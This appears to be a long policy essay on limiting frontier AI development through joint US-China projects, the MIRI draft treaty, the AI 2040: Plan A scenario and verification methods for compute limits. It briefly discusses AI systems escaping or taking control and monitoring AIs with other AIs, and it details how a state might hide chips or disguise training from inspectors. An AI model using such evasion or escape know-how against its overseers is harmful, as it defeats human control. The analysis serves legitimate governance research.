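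Splitting the key to the encrypted weights between the partners, as MacAskill suggests for allies, would help more. MAGIC's neutral location would also help, because neither partner could simply send soldiers to the building, though even with both measures the staff would still keep the knowledge they had gained.

### Deadlock and capture

A laboratory run by two equal partners can deadlock when they disagree, because neither has a majority. Forethought expects an allied project to suffer less from deadlock than a global one under the United Nations, where great powers have vetoes in the Security Council. The International Space Station avoided the problem by giving the United States the lead role in managing it, but China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in a shared laboratory.

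A joint laboratory could let either partner halt a training run but require both to agree to start one. Under MAGIC, a deadlock would then do little harm, because the moratorium would hold back everyone else too. OpenSeek has no moratorium, so a long dispute would let private companies overtake it, and both governments would go back to supporting their own companies. Under either design, the partners would be tempted to use the right to halt a run in other disputes. China, for example, might use it to protest against arms sales to Taiwan.

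A single laboratory would also attract anyone who wanted to seize power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that courts and constitutions could restrain a faction that controlled both the most powerful AI and the army. They suggest using international cooperation to base checks and balances on "real divisions of hard power". In a joint laboratory, an American faction that tried to take over the system would face a Chinese government with its own armed forces and strong reason to expose the plot, and vice versa.

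A shared laboratory protects the partners from each other better than it protects the rest of the world from them. The United States and China could agree to share control and exclude everyone else, and MAGIC's open membership would not prevent this if they supplied most of the chips and researchers.

Two armies would also be no help against an AI that escaped control because every scientist in the building had made the same mistake. To encourage a variety of approaches, Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own research, although a network would give spies more places to attack.

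### Everyone outside

Like an allied project, a joint laboratory would have to stop others from building AGI first. MAGIC relies on cloud companies for this, which leaves a large gap because armed forces and the biggest technology companies have their own chips.

Admitting China would make this problem smaller than it is for an allied project. The two leading AI powers would be on the same side, and few other states could build AGI soon or withstand joint pressure not to try. CIGI's protocol would likewise start with a core group of states and later extend to all states.

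The best places to hide a competing project would then be the United States and China. Each would have to search the other's territory for secret data centres about as thoroughly as if the shared laboratory did not exist. If they agreed to such searches and trusted the results, they would already have most of what they needed to limit AGI development without the laboratory.

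## Agreed limits without a joint laboratory: the MIRI draft and AI 2040: Plan A

Two detailed proposals set limits on AI development without a shared laboratory. A draft treaty from MIRI would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China slow AI development together and reach superintelligence in 2040. Both proposals put the US and Chinese governments in charge and assume that neither trusts the other.

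### A ceiling on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting AI progress before any system can automate AI research. The agreement would regulate training compute, which inspectors can measure, because a treaty cannot easily ban superintelligence by name. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test for.

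The MIRI draft forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report, and a thousandth of the level above which MacAskill's draft requires approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer could not train another model like it. People could keep using existing models.

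Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a low limit, though they would let negotiators change it.

### Sixteen chips

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would track down existing chips, and inspectors would follow new ones from the factory.

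Some arithmetic shows what the number 16 achieves. In good conditions, at the low numerical precision that speeds up training, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the forbidden level after

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. They would reach 10^22, the level that requires approval, in about a week. A small company could therefore do a good deal of ordinary work on its own machines, but anyone who used them to cheat would have to wait a long time for the result.

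Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only newly produced chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. They also expect voluntary registration to fail because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

### Stopping research as well

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same ability would take 1/27 of the compute, and 16 chips could do the two-year job in under a month. After a little over four years, a run too small to need approval could match the largest run the treaty now allows. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's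 language models, reduced the compute needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence methods. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

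Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The research restrictions would also be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check. Monitoring should catch large experiments because they need chips, but a few people with a whiteboard may be enough to develop a good idea.

### Enforcement and its price

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other states with power over AI development. States that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If one of these states still worked towards superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting its project. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the two strongest AI powers would jointly threaten third countries.

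Wide enforcement matters because partial deals don't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone would probably gain a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement the world would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a risk that no other industry would be allowed to take.

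Whether a leading country would accept a halt depends on how bad it considers extinction. In the earlier example, racing was worth 75 − 175*d* to the leader, where *d* is the chance of disaster. Suppose a halt preserves only 30 of the 100 points of benefit, and the leader receives 60 per cent of them, or 18. The leader then prefers the halt only if *d* is above about 0.33. But that example counts a disaster as −100, as bad as victory is good. If extinction counts as −1,000 instead, racing is worth 75 − 1,075*d*, and the leader prefers the halt once *d* passes about 0.05. A president who agreed with MIRI about the odds could therefore still refuse to sign if he considered extinction no worse than other ways of losing.

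The halt would end once researchers had a track record of several years in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Other possible conditions are strong protection against misuse and an AI project under global monitoring, so the treaty could lead to something like the joint laboratory.

Governments do not want such a treaty yet, so an appendix describes how to reach it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 would fit the early stages. Arms control has usually developed gradually, but in this case delay makes the final treaty harder to verify, as Marsh warned.

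### How Plan A reaches a deal

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on 9 July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a disaster scenario that Vice President JD Vance had read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of *AI 2040: Plan A*, explains its reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario makes one deliberately unrealistic assumption, that the United States makes only good decisions. Every other country acts in its own interests, even if that means obstructing the Americans.

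In AI 2040: Plan A, AI companies are close to starting an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s. After a series of alarming new models, the American government concludes that it has lost control of events, but its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president proposes joint limits, and China accepts. Chinese leaders share the American fears of upheaval and extinction, and since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position.

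This account of China's motives is believable. American consent is harder to explain because the United States could lose its lead, and the scenario explains it by assuming a wise president.

In AI 2040: Plan A, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. Under the plan, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029 while the countries set up the system.

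It then resumes under a ceiling on how capable AI may become. The two governments raise the ceiling together and hold back the invention of better algorithms, so that most progress comes from additional chips. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still own their data centres, train models and sell them to customers worldwide. Other countries follow the rules in return for access, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth, but they have little real say.

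### Why 2040

In AI 2040: Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Plan A argues that a ten-year delay is long enough to make superintelligence much safer, and that a much longer delay would bring its own dangers.

The greatest risk is that the deal collapses. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. If an AI deal had a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a computer no bigger than a university's could train a dangerous AI and inspectors could not find every computer of that size. And the world would wait longer for AI's help against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

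The remaining reason is the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a government using its hidden chips for a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That may be optimistic. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about eleven weeks. The estimate therefore depends on the hidden project having poor algorithms as well as few chips.

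In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising when AI reaches the level of the greatest human geniuses. Millions or even billions of these systems work on medicine, economic growth and, above all, alignment. Nobody assumes that they are trustworthy, so they run in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The ceiling stays at this level because these precautions would not contain a superintelligence.

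Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that these systems are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone staging a coup. An intelligence explosion follows soon after, although Alexander thinks it should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise that.

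This transfer needs AI with sound judgement about values, as well as AI that follows instructions. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agreed this might be very hard and wished they had thought about it more carefully. Plan A mostly relies on many people having years to study AI at around human level.

### Publishing the research

Plan A's most unusual feature is that nearly all AI research becomes public at once. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls this "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the two countries also use this transparency to decide what to regulate, since each sees what the other is working on and can propose a ban.

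The plan separates the data centres that run finished models from those that develop new ones. Development centres keep two internal databases. One holds model weights and other sensitive material, and no person can view its contents directly. The other holds the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone can request information from the second database, and whatever leaves the building is copied to a public record. The public can also buy computing time there to run their own experiments on the newest models.

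To stop thieves from stealing the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Astral Codex Ten claims that copying the weights over the network would then take decades, but this is true only if the model is enormous or the thief can use only a small part of the connection. Copying a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about three weeks if nothing else were sent. The protection must therefore come largely from the public record, in which somebody might notice the theft.

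The supplement gives several reasons for such openness. Today the experts who best understand a new model work for the company that wants to release it, so officials have nobody independent to ask. Publication would let academics and competitors check the company's safety claims. It would discourage risky research, because a company that found a better but more dangerous method would have to share it with all its competitors. Publication would also make it much harder for a company or government to train secret loyalties into a model, which was one of Forethought's main fears about a single Western project.

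The drawback is that secret projects can read the research too. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak to them. The figure would be 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure perimeter and released only edited reports, and 14 per cent if they were forbidden to leave or communicate with the outside. The authors still prefer publication, because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They also admit that companies might avoid safety tests with embarrassing results, and that leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the idea.

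Openness is easiest to justify when algorithms improve slowly, as the deal intends. If progress sped up, the same policy would give hidden projects the algorithmic advances they lack.

### Plans A to D

The name Plan A comes from Greenblatt's 2025 classification, which sorts the possibilities by the strength of the will to slow down. The scenario adds Plan S, a complete halt.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time gained for safety work |
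|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a deal that both can verify | About a decade |
| B | The US government, while it tries to keep China behind | Part of the American lead |
| C | The leading company, by itself | Part of its lead over competitors |
| D | Almost nobody, though a few worried employees do what they can | Very little |
| S | Everyone, by halting frontier development | More than 25 years |

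Plan B is the national race. Its advantages are that it does not need China's consent and would still be available if talks failed. AI 2040: Plan A ranks it below a deal, partly because it gains little time. If Scher and colleagues are right that the American lead is about six months, even a government willing to give up its whole lead would have only that long to solve alignment, unless it could hold China back with chip controls or sabotage.

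The race would also continue. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* treats racing as a central cause of the risk that AI takes control, because each developer accepts dangerous methods for fear that a competitor will use them first. If the United States won, a few officials and executives would control the only superintelligence. The research would have to stay secret from China, and that secrecy would also hide it from the American public. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival that expected the United States to win might use force.

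Plan B is also an American president's best alternative if talks about Plan A fail, so a deal would be easiest to reach while the United States is ahead but doubts that it can win safely.

### Two different uses of time

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stays allowed | Existing models, narrow AI and small training runs | New general models, up to a rising ceiling |
| Research | Banned if it advances general AI | Public, with limits on new algorithms |
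| How long it must hold | Possibly decades | About ten years |
| Who is in control | A council led by the US and China | The two governments, which hand some powers to AI around 2040 |
| What remains if it fails | Today's AI, and chips in known places | AI at genius level and far more chips |

The last row may matter most. If the MIRI treaty collapsed after ten years, each country would restart from roughly where it had stopped, and could do so quickly because the treaty leaves chips and factories intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the chips and factories could delay a restart by a decade or more, but would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

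If Plan A collapsed after ten years, both countries would be much closer to superintelligence than they are now. They would also know more about alignment, so the race that followed might be safer than one today, but only if the research had gone well.

Plan A tries to deter a collapse of the agreement by putting each country's data centres where the other could destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. He also thinks it could encourage a first strike. Unlike some nuclear weapons, these data centres would not survive an attack, so a government that feared losing its own might seize or destroy its rival's during a false alarm. This second objection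 is strong. Exposing less, such as only part of each side's chips, would reduce the temptation to strike first but also weaken the deterrent.

### Critics who want a full halt

Some critics think Plan A permits far too much. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that if researchers share their ideas freely, they will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and controlling large data centres would then be useless. He would restrict advanced research to a few people with security clearances, make it a crime to pass on their findings, and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories.

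An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, although he was open to them if there was enough political will. Another commenter argued that if the US and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly, and the deal would last only if each feared the technology enough to leave it alone. The critic conceded that this would be very bad, but he still wanted the delay.

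Another proposal in that discussion, "Plan A*", reverses the scenario's method. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. Its proposer thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would be easier to enforce, because chips are easier to count than ideas, but each hidden chip would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved.

In one of its replies, the AI Futures Project describes Plan S, a complete halt, as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Its objections, as summarised by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, are that a halt would almost certainly collapse eventually and could not stop every secret project. A secret project could soon have the best AI in the world under a halt, whereas under Plan A it would face legal AI systems far stronger than its own. MIRI would answer that the legal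 systems are themselves the danger. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can safely contain and use AI as clever as the best humans. If they can, ten years of alignment work by such AI would be very valuable, but otherwise Plan A would only delay the disaster.

### Critics who doubt the politics

No government has endorsed either plan. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who such scenarios are for, because they contain ideas too strange for most politicians.

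A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raises a more specific objection, that politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects and would have to accept that the two are inseparable before a deal made sense to them. If they did, the commenter expects them to take over the AI companies, using powers such as the Defense Production Act, because voters dislike the companies and nationalisation is a simpler promise than a treaty. A government would have no reason to negotiate unless it believed in superintelligence, and if it did, it would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands.

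The objection is persuasive, but it weakens only part of Plan A. The deal needs visible data centres and matching ceilings, which state laboratories could accept as easily as companies. But nationalisation would remove the competition that Plan A relies on to prevent a concentration of power. It would also mean that a national AGI programme came before any deal, which would alarm Beijing.

American hawks doubt that China would comply with an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own people did not. Both plans are designed to address this suspicion by relying on inspectors and monitored chips instead of Chinese courts. The argument is stronger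 against research bans, which give inspectors less to look at.

### Critics who fear state power or lost benefits

A state that tracks chips, approves training runs and keeps lists of researchers has tools that a dictator could use. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They would limit abuse by keeping the new powers narrow and having several countries share them. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

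Plan A is more open but requires more trust at the end, when AI systems take command of nuclear weapons. Its safeguards also depend on people. In some of Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works well but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee.

Other critics worry about the benefits the world would miss. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wished that Plan A had considered what happens if AI stops improving itself or improves only slowly, in which case the limits would delay useful inventions without preventing a catastrophe. Alexander accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Otherwise, he argues, even the slower progress under Plan A would bring annual economic growth above 100 per cent and a cure for cancer by 2035, which is much faster change than most opponents of regulation expect.

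Such growth would put the agreement at risk. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, giving China a strong reason to break the agreement. The scenario therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. By then the two governments would be regulating each other's economies as well as their AI, which is far more than they originally agreed to.

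Time may be the most immediate difficulty. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it now expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, two years before the halt in its own scenario and perhaps before the monitoring technology could be ready. In *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, it had already set out steps that the United States could take alone. The first is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models. However, MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

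## How states could check each other's AI development

A government that signs an agreement to limit AI must find any chips and data centres that the other side has not declared, and confirm that the declared ones are being used as their operators claim. A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest way to do it, so one weak check can undermine the whole system.

Two reports cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written at MIRI, assumes that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars, and looks for checks that would make a forbidden training run at least a hundred times slower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, three using hardware and three relying on people. Both reports describe verification as possible, but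 most of the hardware does not yet exist in a form that two hostile governments could trust.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The difficulty of the search depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100 at a precision that developers commonly use for training, and suppose that a run gets 40 per cent of that speed out of it. In 90 days the chip performs

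0.4 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The number of chips a run needs is the size of the run divided by this figure. The table assumes each chip draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the power used for cooling.

| Size of the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts |
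| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |

MacAskill's limit is in the top row and the MIRI draft's is in the bottom one. A cheat willing to take a year would need even fewer chips, since about 80 could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The earlier estimate for 16 chips assumed lower precision, which would make each chip about twice as fast.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size each kind of enforcement fails. They expect that under a very low limit, governments could still control known chips and track new ones but would fail to find hidden sites. A small site looks like an ordinary building, so there would be far more buildings to search.

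Better algorithms make this worse every year. At the threefold annual improvement that the MIRI draft cites, an ability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in three years and 320 in a little over four. A fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would by then permit what it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit to keep up would mean that inspectors had to look for much smaller sites.

Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Chips in a run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections, so companies put them in one data centre or a few. In experiments on small models, researchers have made separate groups of chips exchange results a hundred times less often with little loss of quality, and have also compressed the results about a hundredfold. If these methods work for the largest models, a developer could split 32,000 chips among a hundred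 buildings, with 320 in each. Inspectors would then need to find these small sites even if the limit were high.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching mainly for the buildings that house them. A chip registry lists the owner and location of every AI chip above a certain speed. Operators report their chips and update the registry when they sell or move one, and inspectors check a sample.

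New chips are fairly easy to register, because production depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of fast memory. Inspectors at fewer than 20 factories could record each chip and follow it through packaging and testing to a registered data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production at a factory that refused to admit inspectors.

Existing chips are harder to account for, because no government has kept such records. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for about thirty simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Plan A's more hopeful estimate is that 1.5 per cent, or about 300,000 chips, would escape. Knowing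 who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

Marsh thinks the United States could start a registry alone. Its intelligence agencies could look for data centres abroad, and at home the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report their chips. The United States could later compare its list with a Chinese one.

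A registry of data centres would show an enemy where to attack. Stalin had the same fear about inspectors, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A data centre's location is also much less valuable to a competitor than the model inside it.

States could also check the location of chips remotely. Servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Nobody has to enter the building, and the other side learns only the chip's general area. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in its place. Current chips probably do not protect their keys well enough to stop a major power from extracting them.

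### Satellites and power records

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A cooling tower helps to identify the site, which may occupy only 2,000 square metres, because just 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a supermarket and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

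Electricity records could help a government find another country's AI data centres, because they show which customers use a lot of power day and night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also do this, and a site with 320 chips uses no more power than many mid-size businesses. The government would normally need help from the other country's power companies to obtain the records, which would also show how busy that country's factories were.

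Satellites are already in orbit and can observe a country without its permission. They would help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but would help very little with one of 10^24 FLOP. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a state that carefully disguised a site might still hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Inspectors and cameras

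Inspections need the least new technology of any verification method. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, check the identifying numbers on a random sample of chips, and install cameras so that nobody could remove or replace chips unseen. They could also watch the entrances, as the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons allowed at certain missile plants. In an emergency, they could confirm that an operator had cut off a data centre's power.

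Letting inspectors count chips reveals little sensitive information beyond the layout of the building. Inspectors who could also read the code could answer almost any question about what the chips were doing, but they would see methods that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors might live on site, with limited contact with their own country, until what they knew was out of date. That could take between a few months and two years when AI is advancing quickly.

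The report's most useful general point is that giving inspectors more access can make up for a lack of verification technology. Governments that let inspectors see almost everything could start checking each other soon, while those that insist on secrecy will have to wait for devices that can check a claim without revealing the information behind it.

### Staff who might talk

A secret AI project needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under their proposed whistleblower programme, staff could read in confidence what their employer had declared, report anonymously and receive a reward. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them.

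The more people work on a project, the more likely it is that someone will report a violation. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting one, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be about 18 per cent. A government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems that take over research will make small teams more capable.

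Interviews put pressure on people who would not volunteer information, because a group that lies has to keep its stories consistent. Both interviews and voluntary reports could expose trade secrets, so the parties would agree in advance what inspectors may ask. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but third countries cannot easily check their evidence. All three methods have long histories and need little preparation. They are also among the few that could reveal forbidden research done without many chips.

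*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with limits on such research. It acknowledges that people trying to evade the limits could learn from work on verification, and that governments could use the same methods for harm.

### Accounting for declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator has to explain how the chips have been used. In a method known as compute accounting, the operator logs every job and shows that the unchecked hours of chip time are too few for a forbidden run.

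Suppose inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip time in a 32,000-chip data centre over 90 days. The other 5 per cent is equivalent to 1,600 chips running for the whole period, which could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a twentieth of a 10^26 FLOP limit but five times a 10^24 FLOP limit. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to account for at least 99 per cent of the chip time, and unexplained hours at several data centres could still add up to a violation.

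Logs from honest developers will also show gaps between the compute a run requires and the compute it uses. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that requires 10^25 FLOP may use 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra compute for something else.

### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can check a training log by repeating part of the training. The operator saves the training data, the settings and, at intervals, copies of the model. Inspectors then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and see whether they get the same result.

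If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the example of an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator, however many records there are in total. Checking a very large company therefore need not cost much more than checking a small one.

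Repeating a computation to check it may give a different result even if the operator was honest, because computers round numbers and small differences in the order of operations can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes this problem for inference, the running of a finished model. On Nvidia hardware, results can match exactly without slowing the system, provided that the software avoids one type of operation and the operator records details such as the chip model and the exact weights. Inspectors could check enough samples with tens to hundreds of ordinary processors.

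*OVIG* (2026) checks training by repeating the work on different hardware, allowing for differences that arise even when nobody cheats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a model into blocks and saves a fingerprint of the data passing between them, so that a customer can check one small block instead of the whole job. These methods make re-running more practical, but two rival governments would still have to agree on where to do it.

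The location matters because inspectors need the model weights, code and data, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. The two sides would need a data centre that both trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side provide and guard the computers while the inspected side controls the building's exits and cables, so that little more than the inspectors' verdict can leave. Even then, each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips before they arrived.

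Inspectors can re-run the declared work to confirm that it took place, but this would not rule out other work on the same chips, so they would also need to observe the chips.

### Security features inside chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could issue a signed certificate for every job, recording which model, code and data produced the result. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secret information without showing it to each other. An inspector could use it to test a model for dangerous abilities without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the operator. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried this with Anthropic. Inspectors would still need good tests, and the science of testing AI models is immature.

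Of all the hardware methods, these features would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing. But they are hard to trust, because the chip that does the work also produces the evidence about it. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. China might also suspect that an American company had built in a secret way to defeat them. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

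A chip could also shut down unless an authority regularly renewed its licence, which would make hidden chips useless as well. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Devices attached to chips

A separate device avoids some of these problems. One proposed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a simple secure processor beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record samples of the AI chip's memory or limit which other chips it can communicate with. Both sides could examine a simple processor more thoroughly than a modern AI chip, and engineers could add it to chips already in use.

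Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. The inspecting government gets only the hashes and can later challenge the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

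The device does not exist yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to prevent the operator of a data centre from sending out the results of secret work unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the work itself. Guards would also be needed to make sure there are no other cables or transmitters.

Sensors that measure electricity reveal even less about the content of the work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached such a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, then flagged anything different. It detected at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different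 ways. When training and permitted work alternated, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, half of them within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Kimpson compares this with two other studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, whose programs learned from examples of training. They were 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but in the second study the detection rate fell to 43 per cent for one unfamiliar disguise. A monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like seems safer, because inspectors do not have to anticipate every trick. But if the operator corrupts the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

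The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if each of 32,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 3,600 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also need temporary access to the code to confirm that the original recording showed only permitted work.

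### Data centres that can run models but not train them

If inspectors could confirm compliance only when chips were switched off, AI companies would lose their main source of income and would fight any agreement. Marsh therefore proposes equipment that would convert a data centre to inference only, so that it could run models from an approved list but not train new ones. The government would pay for development and test the equipment in small American data centres. It could then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion, and train a few thousand installers and auditors to do the work if a deal was reached.

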